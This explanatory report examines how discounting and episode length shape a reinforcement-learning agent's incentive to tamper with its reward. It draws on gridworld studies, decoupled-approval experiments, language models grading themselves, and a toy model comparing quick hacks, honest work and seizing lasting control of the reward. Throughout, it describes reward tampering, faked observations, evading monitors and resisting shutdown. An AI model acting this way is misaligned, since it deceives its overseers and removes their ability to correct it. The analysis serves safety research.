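# How discounting and time horizon change an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward

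## What are reward tampering, discounting and episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour during training to collect more reward. Reward tampering means interfering with whatever produces that number instead of doing the task the designer had in mind. An agent may gain a great deal or nothing by tampering, and this depends a lot on timing. Some kinds of interference raise the reward immediately but only briefly, while others lower it at first and then raise it for a long time. How an agent ranks them depends on how much weight it gives to late reward relative to early reward (discounting) and on when the scoring stops (the end of the episode).

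### A grid with rocks, diamonds and two switches

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies reward tampering in a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell per time step. Some cells hold rocks or diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. A few cells form a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, so a diamond adds 1 to the reward at every step while it remains in the area.

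The state is the arrangement of everything on the board at a given moment, an action is a single move, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A standard agent, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Their second version makes the reward itself adjustable. One number sets the reward for a rock in the goal area, and another sets the reward for a diamond. Each number is either +1 or −1, and each has a tile that flips it when the agent stands there. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the diamond number to +1 and the rock number to −1, as the designer intends. At the start, however, the numbers are wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. The designer hopes that the agent will visit the user to correct the numbers and then fetch diamonds.

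An optimal standard agent instead sets both numbers to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area, which maximises the quantity its designer gave it to maximise. If one of each ends up there, the reward is 2 per step, whereas under the intended numbers the two would cancel out to 0.

The two tiles are one part of the reward channel, which is everything between the state of the world and the number the agent receives. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several places where an agent could interfere with this channel: the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations that the function takes as input, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result. In a third version of the gridworld, the agent can tamper with its observations. It sees only four cells at a time, and by visiting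 a certain tile it can add fake diamonds to its view. It fills the view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving any real diamonds.

### Tampering and gaming

Reward hacking is the broader term for getting high reward in any way the designer would reject. Leike and colleagues divide it into tampering and gaming. An agent that games its reward leaves the reward channel alone and exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. In their Atari example, an agent trained against a frozen, learned model of the reward. Its score according to the model rose while its score in the actual game plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. It did this without altering the model. An agent playing Super Mario World could in theory tamper with its reward, because certain sequences of moves make the console run arbitrary code, which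 the agent could use to raise its score.

Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A more accurate reward function helps against gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the reward function however accurate it is, so it calls for better protection of the software, hardware and feedback.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user tile, even though this flips nothing, because the designer had assumed that the agent would not do so. They also point out that the board's states, moves and rewards are not enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. One must also specify which tiles make up the reward function and what the designer assumed about them. They classify faking observations as a special type of gaming, because the reward function is intact but responds to false inputs. This report counts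 it as tampering because it still interferes with the channel.

### Quick hacks and durable seizures

Acts of tampering and cheating also differ in how long they keep producing reward. A quick hack produces reward immediately but only briefly. For example, a coding agent that prints the expected answers to a known set of tests, without solving the problem, passes those tests but gets nothing further from the trick. A durable seizure gives the agent lasting control of the reward channel, but the agent must usually spend time, forgo reward or risk discovery first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single action named REWIRE fixes every later reward at a value higher than any legitimate activity can earn.

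Altering the tiles in the gridworld is closer to a seizure than to a quick hack. The agent has to walk to a tile to change its number, but the change then lasts unless the agent visits the user again. If the user instead corrected the numbers after every step, the same move would be a quick hack, good for one step's extra reward. How long tampering keeps raising the agent's reward depends as much on who repairs the channel, and how soon, as on the act itself.

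### How much a later reward counts

To compare a gain now with a stream of gains later, an agent needs a rate of exchange. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard one. The return from time t onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ once more. With γ = 0 the agent is completely myopic: only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing.

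| γ | Weight of a reward 1 step later | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | Return from a reward of 1 at every step, for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |

The last column equals 1/(1−γ), which is also a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, the number of steps over which later reward still carries much weight. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a horizon of 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and describes the rewards beyond that point as very small. This understates their weight a little. For a steady stream of reward, the share of the total weight that lies more than n steps ahead is γⁿ, so at γ = 0.99 about 37% lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps that covers all but a chosen share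 ε of the weight. This number is log ε / log γ, rounded up, so covering all but 1% takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

How much real time an effective horizon covers depends on the length of each step. A discount factor of γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, which Murphy converts to two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. If each step were a day's work, the same discount factor would give a horizon of 20 days.

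Discounting also gives an agent a reason to finish sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This slight difference favours the shorter route, whether or not the designer would approve of it.

In the gridworld, an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to walk five cells to a tile that would permanently double its reward, but it also has no reason to walk five cells to a diamond. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A designer who shortens the horizon to make tampering unattractive may therefore also remove the agent's incentive to do its intended task.

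### Where the counting stops

An episode is a set of actions that training scores together, such as one game, one conversation or one attempt at a programming problem. Discounting reduces the weight of later reward, whereas reward that arrives after an episode ends does not count at all for the actions inside it. Episodes may vary in length, as conversations with a chatbot do. If the length is fixed and known in advance, the agent has a fixed horizon, and the discount factor γ can be 1 because the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting. Many training set-ups still use both a discount factor and an episode boundary.

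*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a fixed horizon, where the agent ignores all reward after a set time, with a receding horizon, where it always looks the same number of steps ahead. In a run of 100 steps, an agent with a fixed horizon at step 100 has 95 steps left to plan for at step 5 and only five at step 95. An agent with a receding horizon of ten steps looks ten steps ahead both times. A fixed horizon therefore makes the best action depend on the time left. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives an example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds. A receding horizon has a different drawback, because the agent may keep revising its plans as new rewards come into view and may even put off a reward forever.

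In one common set-up, every episode lasts exactly H steps and the only reward comes at the end. Discounting then multiplies every policy's return by the same power of γ, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states this result as a theorem. Lowering γ to make the agent less far-sighted would therefore not change which policy is best. That depends on the length of the episode and what the final score measures.

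The result fails if an episode can end early on success, because discounting then favours whatever succeeds sooner. A discount factor γ of at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep this bias to at most ξ in episodes of up to H steps. For 100 steps and a bias of at most 0.05, this bound is about 0.9995, much closer to 1 than the 0.99 in the table.

### The discount in training, the preference in the model and the risk of being stopped

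People use the word "discount" for several quantities that can differ. One is a setting in the training algorithm that controls how strongly a reward at one step reinforces the actions that came before. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when nothing in the problem makes later reward worth less and engineers add it to keep sums of reward finite or to make the estimates used in learning less noisy.

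The finished model's time preference is how it in fact trades early reward against late reward, if it pursues reward at all. This may differ from the γ used in training, because training only favours some behaviours over others in the situations that arise during it. Two models that differ only in how they value rewards a year away will score alike in episodes that last an hour. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap" between the reward function that designers supply and the one that an agent's behaviour seems to optimise, and there is no obvious reason why a similar gap could not arise for time preference. In their gridworld analysis, Everitt and colleagues consider only what the training objective favours, not what a trained model might come to pursue.

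The agent may also be stopped at any step, for example because someone switches off the robot or its engine fails. This risk is easy to confuse with discounting because the two can have the same mathematical effect. If a process ends with probability 1−γ after every step, its expected undiscounted reward equals the discounted return with factor γ. An agent that doesn't discount but faces this risk therefore ranks its options the same way as an agent that discounts by γ and faces no risk. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) separates the two by writing p for the chance of shutdown per step, which makes the combined weight per step γ(1−p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this weight is about 0.98, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. With p = 0.1, the horizon falls to about nine steps.

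Discounting by a constant γ is equivalent to a risk of termination only while that risk is constant and outside the agent's control. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models cases where the risk changes with the accumulated costs of the agent's actions. Unlike an agent with a constant γ, an agent in that position can lengthen its horizon by behaving acceptably or, if it is able to, by making itself harder to stop.

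### From incentive to behaviour

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They identify such goals using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what. They note that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present.

An incentive to tamper may not affect an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that never stepped on the diamond tile during training could not have learned from experience what the tile does. Leike and colleagues list insufficient exploration, sparse rewards and badly chosen training settings among the reasons why behaviour departs from what the reward favours. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.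 Tampering can be rare even when the opportunity is plain. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports that Denison and colleagues saw language models tamper with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials built to test for it.

Changing the discount factor γ or the length of an episode directly changes which actions earn the most return. It changes the agent's behavior only through training or the agent's own planning. A shorter horizon removes the later rewards that would outweigh the early losses from seizing control of the reward channel. It also removes the later rewards of patient, honest work, but leaves immediate rewards unchanged, including those from quick hacks. Do shorter horizons therefore make quick hacks more likely and lasting seizures of the reward channel less likely, or the reverse?

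## When does an agent gain by tampering, and where does the discount factor enter?

Whether a shorter horizon discourages an act of tampering depends on the causal path from the action to the reward. Researchers draw these paths in causal influence diagrams.

### Paths from a decision to a reward

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one node can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of that node when it decides. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) distinguish the graph from a full model, which adds the probabilities that link the nodes. The graph alone doesn't show how strongly one node affects another, or whether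 the effect is positive or negative.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks in turn. Does the program have a reason to change the user's opinions? To find out, take its best choice of posts and imagine that the opinions alone responded as if it had chosen different posts, d, with everything else unchanged. If the expected number of clicks would differ for some d, the program has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. In symbols, the condition is

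E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where X is the variable in question, U is the total reward and X_d is the value that X would take under decision d. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it decides.

The diagram alone determines where such an incentive is possible, so there is no need to calculate these expectations. In a diagram with a single decision, some choice of probabilities can produce a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward that the agent counts.

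The path has to start at the decision because an agent may benefit from things it cannot cause. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. Their definition, unlike an earlier one, does not count this as an incentive. By the same reasoning, an agent that cannot reach its reward code has no control incentive on it, however much rewriting the code would increase its reward.

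### The standard learner, step by step

Everitt and colleagues apply this analysis to a learner whose reward function can change, as in the gridworld with two switches. Their diagram of a three-step episode has nodes for the state of the board (S₁, S₂, S₃), the reward function in force (Θ₁, Θ₂, Θ₃) and the reward (R₁, R₂, R₃) at each step, plus two actions, A₁ and A₂. Each reward depends on the board and the reward function at that step. A₁ can change the board, and can also change the reward function if the agent steps on a tile that flips one of the numbers. The change carries over to the next step unless something reverses it.

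The designer wants the agent to earn its reward through the board, along A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. But the agent's action can also affect its reward through the reward function, along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃. A standard agent adds up its rewards regardless of how they arose, so it may have an incentive to tamper. It gains nothing by tampering if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

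This agent sums its rewards to the end of a finite episode without discounting. Adding a discount factor γ gives weight 1 to R₂, the first reward that A₁ can affect, and weight γ to R₃. Any γ above 0 leaves all four paths in place, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change what it depends on. At γ = 0, R₃ drops out of the sum and both paths that end at R₃ disappear, including the honest one. Cutting the optimisation horizon to one step has the same effect, and *MONA* (2025) proves a matching theorem for agents trained that way. Proposals to seal an agent off until its episode ends also rely on later rewards not counting.

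None of this removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Suppose a diamond is already in the goal area, diamonds currently earn −1, and the agent is next to the diamond tile. Stepping onto the tile raises the next reward by 2, so an agent with γ = 0 takes that step.

### Tampering that pays in the same step

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general result about immediate tampering. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest actions earn at most some amount r below 1 on average, and that one tampering action earns exactly 1 and is available in every state. An agent that always tampers collects 1/(1−γ), the highest return possible. An agent that acts honestly now and as well as possible afterwards collects at most r + γ/(1−γ). The difference is at least

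1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) − r = 1 − r

and γ has cancelled out. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, tampering is better by at least 0.2 whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

This result depends largely on the assumption that the action is always available, so that tampering now never spoils a later opportunity. If a supervisor could notice the tampering and lock the agent out, the agent would risk losing future reward, which matters to an agent with a high γ but not to one with γ = 0.

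Africa and Ting also trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. Each round of training used only that round's reward, so the optimisation horizon was in effect one round. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. When Llama summarised news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, both were about 0.20. In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. Its grades exceeded its real scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when its grades set the reward, so overconfidence accounted for a good part of the inflation.

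The set-up makes tampering about as easy as it could be, since the model only has to write a high number. Still, the results show that training with no regard for later reward can produce tampering. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace the task.

### The diagram shows whether, the discount sets how much

When the gain from tampering comes later, γ matters a great deal, but the diagram cannot show this. At γ = 0.01, the diagram still contains a path to a reward ten steps after the first, although that reward has a weight of 10⁻²⁰. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

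In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the REWIRE action permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice M, the highest ordinary reward. Suppose the constant is 2.1M and the agent earns nothing during the step it spends rewiring. Its return is then 2.1γM/(1−γ), compared with M/(1−γ) for an agent that earns M at every step without rewiring. Rewiring gives the higher return only if 2.1γ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.48. At γ = 0.4, rewiring would still raise the agent's later rewards, but the agent does better by leaving the reward alone.

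A high γ doesn't guarantee a large incentive either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) calculates optimal behaviour in small gridworld tasks with a bounded reward and a tampering button, at γ = 0.99. In one task, the best policy presses the button once, at the start, and then reaches the goal, in 12 steps. This policy is worth only 0.012 more than the best one without tampering, and a penalty of just over 0.011 per press stops the tampering. In a faster-changing version of the task, the best policy presses twice and gains 0.048, and a penalty above 0.035 stops it. The gains are small because the agent can earn nearly as much without tampering.

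*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises the expected sum of its reward until the end of time. It argues that the agent's optimal policy is to tamper and then prevent anyone from switching it off or undoing the tampering. The argument depends on the agent maximising that very long sum, and training doesn't optimise for this when it scores each episode separately.

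### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that does not change the agent's horizon. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores those futures with its current reward function. A standard agent at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state with the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It cannot influence Θₖ, because that function was in place before it chose its action.

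If the agent later flipped the reward for rocks to +1, its future self would receive more reward for them. But the agent scores its plans with its present reward function, so the flip adds nothing to the plan's value. This works against both immediate and delayed tampering, and the agent can remain patient because task rewards still count however late they arrive. A short horizon excludes the later reward that tampering would lead to, whereas this method prevents changes to the reward function from affecting how the agent values its plans.

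If the reward function changes, the agent will start to pursue something else and may undo its earlier work. In the gridworld, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again once the user corrects the function. How the agent responds to this possibility depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

An agent that foresees changes to its reward function has a reason to prevent them. In the diagram, a new path runs from A₁ through Θ₂ to the agent's own next action A₂, then to the board and a later reward. The agent wants its future self to keep pursuing its present aims, so it protects its present reward function, including any mistakes in it. In the gridworld it stays away from both switches, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Because the path ends at a later reward, the strength of this motive depends on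 γ, and the motive disappears at γ = 0.

The other variant plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions, so it has no incentive to change or protect that function. In the gridworld, it leaves the switches alone, doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, and collects diamonds as the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the variants based on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

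Both results depend on assumptions that can fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other programs can inspect the function, the agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The score for a future state must also depend only on that state, not on which function is in force by then. The variant that foresees changes to the function also requires that the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to see how the user reacts.

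### False inputs

None of this stops an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In the diagram, the action changes how the observation depends on the world, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. Scoring the future with the present reward function doesn't help, because that function would also give the false observation a high score.

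The table shows which paths remain under each arrangement. The last column is for the agent that ignores later changes to its function.

| Path | What the agent does | γ above 0 | γ = 0 | Present function used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | Task, paid at once | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ | Task, paid later | Remains | Gone | Remains |
| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Alters function, paid at once | Remains | Remains | Gone |
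| A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ | Alters function, paid later | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| A₁ → false observation → R₂ | Fakes input, paid at once | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A short horizon may even make faked inputs more attractive. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens with pictures of diamonds also blinds itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this partly deters the agent, because it needs accurate observations to choose its later actions. But those actions affect only later rewards, which an agent with γ = 0 ignores, so it loses nothing by blinding itself.

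As a solution, Everitt and colleagues propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. A car that knows it has faked its position would then earn no reward for doing so. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. They argue for this design using diagrams and gridworld examples, and leave it to others to build and test it in practical learning systems.

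### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents using approval. At each step, a supervisor rates an action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be. Since the rating already reflects those consequences, the agent can maximise only the next rating, with γ = 0. A completely myopic agent can therefore carry out a long task, provided that the supervisor has good foresight.

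Myopia alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, as one of their small examples shows. The agent can take a good action, which the supervisor rates 1, or a bad action, which the supervisor rates 0. But taking the bad action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. An agent that gets ratings for the actions it takes therefore receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, and learns to take the bad one.

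With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. Suppose the agent currently takes the bad action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating, whichever action the agent asked about. The good action gets an average rating of 6 and the bad one 5, so learning favours the good action. Because tampering raises both ratings equally, it gives the agent no reason to prefer the action that caused it.

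Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. Their decoupled version of Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action, came to prefer the good action in 98 of 100 runs of the small example, while the ordinary version never did. The decoupled method needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, the success rate fell to 15%, because the agent's preferences drift during training and it tends to ask about the bad action in the same periods when it takes that action. The bad action then gets credit for the inflated ratings.

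The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks stores its feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts only the next piece of feedback, while moving the other corrupts all feedback from then on. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10. The policy gradient method in the table adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

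| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, discounted reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably mostly accidental. The largest drop comes with the switch from discounted reward to myopic approval, before any decoupling. The short horizon may not explain all of it, because the switch also changed the kind of feedback. The ratings came from a network that had learned from the true reward, so they were like those of a supervisor with very good foresight. The videos give clearer evidence about the horizon. In them, the myopic agents without decoupling tampered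 when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one.

On another task, both kinds of approval agent tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent. The supervisor in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, so decoupling made little difference. It made more difference in 1,000 randomly generated small environments. The policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in all of these environments with decoupling, but in 35% of them without it.

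The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the supervisor's rating only for questions about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. The guarantee also requires a supervisor who can judge actions that the agent never carries out, which may be harder than judging results. How well myopia protects against tampering depends on how much a single action can do. If the agent chooses among broad instructions that another system carries out over many small steps, one "action" could include finding the blocks, walking to them and moving them. Even an agent with γ = 0 could then have a reason to choose that action.

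## Does a short horizon favour quick hacks over lasting control of the reward?

An impatient agent should prefer quick hacks, which yield reward immediately, while a patient agent should prefer seizing lasting control of its reward, which yields more later. It is less clear whether any agent between these extremes would do its intended task. We can use a small model to answer this, though its numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any real system.

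### A model with three choices

At each step the agent can do one of three things.

- Work honestly, which pays r = 1.
- Hack, which pays h = 3 for that step. With chance p = 1/2, a monitor catches the agent, which then earns 0 at every later step.
- Begin a seizure, which takes k = 20 steps at a reward of 0. With chance q = 1/2 it succeeds, and the agent earns R = 10 at every step from then on. Otherwise the agent earns 0 from then on.

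Suppose the agent hacks once and then works. It gains h − r = 2 immediately. With chance p, it loses all its later honest reward, which is worth γr/(1−γ). Hacking therefore beats working when

h − r > pγr/(1−γ)

With these numbers, the condition is 2 > 0.5γ/(1−γ), which holds for any γ below 0.8. An agent that plans to hack at every step until the monitor catches it faces the same threshold, because if one hack is worth the risk, the next one is too.

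Honest work for ever is worth r/(1−γ). A successful seizure pays R per step instead of r, but it succeeds only with chance q and the payments start k steps late, so it is worth γ^k × qR/(1−γ). The factor 1−γ cancels, and seizure beats work when

γ^k > r/(qR)

The right-hand side is 1/5. For k = 20, γ must be above about 0.923.

| γ | Work for ever | Hack until caught | Seize | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
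| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Hack |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.00001 | Hack |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.5 | 6.1 | Work |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.7 | 36 | Seize |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.9 | 409 | Seize |

In this model, a short horizon favours quick hacks and a long one favours seizing lasting control of the reward. The agent works honestly when the discount factor γ is between 0.8 and 0.923, which corresponds to an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of 5 to about 13 steps. In this range, it values later reward enough not to risk it on a quick hack, but not enough to give up 20 steps of reward for a chance at lasting control.

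At γ = 0.923, seizing control is worth as much as working, even though the seizure takes 20 steps and the agent's effective horizon is only 13. A fifth of the total discount weight still lies more than 20 steps ahead, and after those 20 steps seizure yields, on average, five times as much reward as work. Raising γ adds little to the value of hacking, because the agent gets away with an average of one hack before the one that gets it caught. Hacking is therefore never worth more than 6.

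### How quickly the agent can take control

The agent works honestly at intermediate values of γ only if seizing control of the reward is slow. If seizure takes five steps instead of 20, it beats work above γ = 0.725, while hacking still beats work below γ = 0.8. Work is then never the best choice, and the agent switches directly from hacking to seizing near γ = 0.75. A designer who lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.7 to prevent seizure would get hacking instead.

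| Steps needed to seize control | Hacks when γ is | Works when γ is | Seizes when γ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.43 | Never | Above 0.43 |
| 5 | Below 0.75 | Never | Above 0.75 |
| 8 | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
| 20 | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| 100 | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |

The number of steps an agent needs to seize control of its reward depends on its abilities and on how well the designer protects the reward channel. An agent with γ = 0.9 works honestly if seizing control would take 20 steps. A more capable agent with the same γ that needs only ten steps would seize control, because the threshold for γ falls to 0.85. A discount factor that prevents tampering by one system may therefore not prevent it in a more capable successor.

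Weak monitoring can also eliminate the range of discount factors (γ) in which the agent works honestly, because it makes hacking worthwhile at higher γ. If the monitor catches only one hack in ten, hacking beats honest work up to γ = 0.95. Seizing control of the reward becomes better than hacking at about 0.93, so no value of γ produces honest work, even though a seizure takes 20 steps. If the monitor catches every hack, the agent hacks only when γ is below 0.67.

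A patient agent also won't always prefer seizing control of its reward to honest work. If the chance of success were 1 in 20, a seizure would yield an average reward of 0.5 per step, less than honest work, so no value of γ would make it worthwhile.

### When the horizon makes no difference

If the monitor never catches a hack, p is 0 and the agent loses nothing by hacking. It gains 2 per hack whatever its discount factor. Africa and Ting describe the same situation in their proof about tampering.

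A mild penalty can fail to deter hacking at all. Suppose the monitor always stays on, but a caught agent earns 0 for only four steps and then carries on as before. The expected loss from a hack is half of γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which is below 2 for every γ below 1. The hack gains 2, so even a very patient agent will hack.

An instant seizure of control is also attractive at every γ. With k = 0, control yields an average of 5 per step from the start, compared with 3 for a hack and 1 for honest work. Even an agent with γ = 0 takes control, although it places no value on keeping it. Myopia protects against seizures only because they usually take time or reduce reward at first.

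Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar mixture of effects when the reward comes from people whose preferences the system can change. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the horizon. Some recommended myopic systems, some gave examples of harmful influence within a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects. A longer horizon lets the system learn kinds of influence that take many steps, gives the later reward from influence time to outweigh the early loss, and makes the system account for the later harm from influence.

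In one paper's example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first such recommendation, which gives a reward of −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later one at +100. Changing Bob therefore increases total reward if the horizon is longer than two steps. The paper proves a general version for a setting with two possible reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than is possible without the change, then influence is optimal for a sufficiently long horizon.

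Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but erodes their trust, which lowers later reward. A recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The users' loss of trust penalises clickbait even without a monitor, but a myopic system ignores that penalty. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon is not guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

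### The hacking threshold as deterrence

Economists have studied a version of the choice between hacking and working, in which someone can either cheat a partner or preserve a profitable relationship. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good as soon as the other defects.

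Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, trace this kind of threat to James Friedman, whose work on it includes *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). After any deviation, the players return for good to an equilibrium of the single-round game. If they discount the future little enough, this threat outweighs the gain from cheating. In one prisoner's dilemma in their paper, if the discount factor is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for the players to defect in every round. At 1/2, cooperating until someone deviates also becomes an equilibrium.

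The hacking threshold has the same structure. Rearranging the condition from the three-choice model gives

γ < (h − r)/(h − r + pr)

An agent does better by not hacking its reward when its discount factor is above a threshold. This threshold is the immediate gain from hacking divided by the sum of that gain and the expected loss per later step. If every hack is detected, the formula is the same as for a player in a repeated game who expects permanent retaliation for cheating. The threshold is higher when detection is left to chance and half of hacks go unpunished, because the expected loss is smaller.

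Patience makes cooperation possible in the game but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The monitor in the three-choice model, by contrast, follows a fixed rule, so the agent doesn't have to guess what it will do, and honest work is clearly the best choice inside the band.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, provide an even closer parallel. A worker in their model receives a wage w and either makes an effort that costs e or shirks. The employer catches shirkers at a certain rate and fires them. If being unemployed is worth nothing, their condition for honest effort becomes

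detection rate × (w − e) ≥ e × (interest rate + quit rate)

A shirker keeps the whole wage, so w corresponds to the hack's reward h and w − e to the honest reward r. The effort saved, e, is the gain from hacking. Replacing the interest and quit rates with (1−γ)/γ gives the condition under which the agent in the three-choice model doesn't hack. The interest rate measures the worker's impatience, and the quit rate is the chance that the worker will leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving away. Raising either makes shirking more attractive, because a worker who is impatient or expects to leave soon puts less value on keeping the job.

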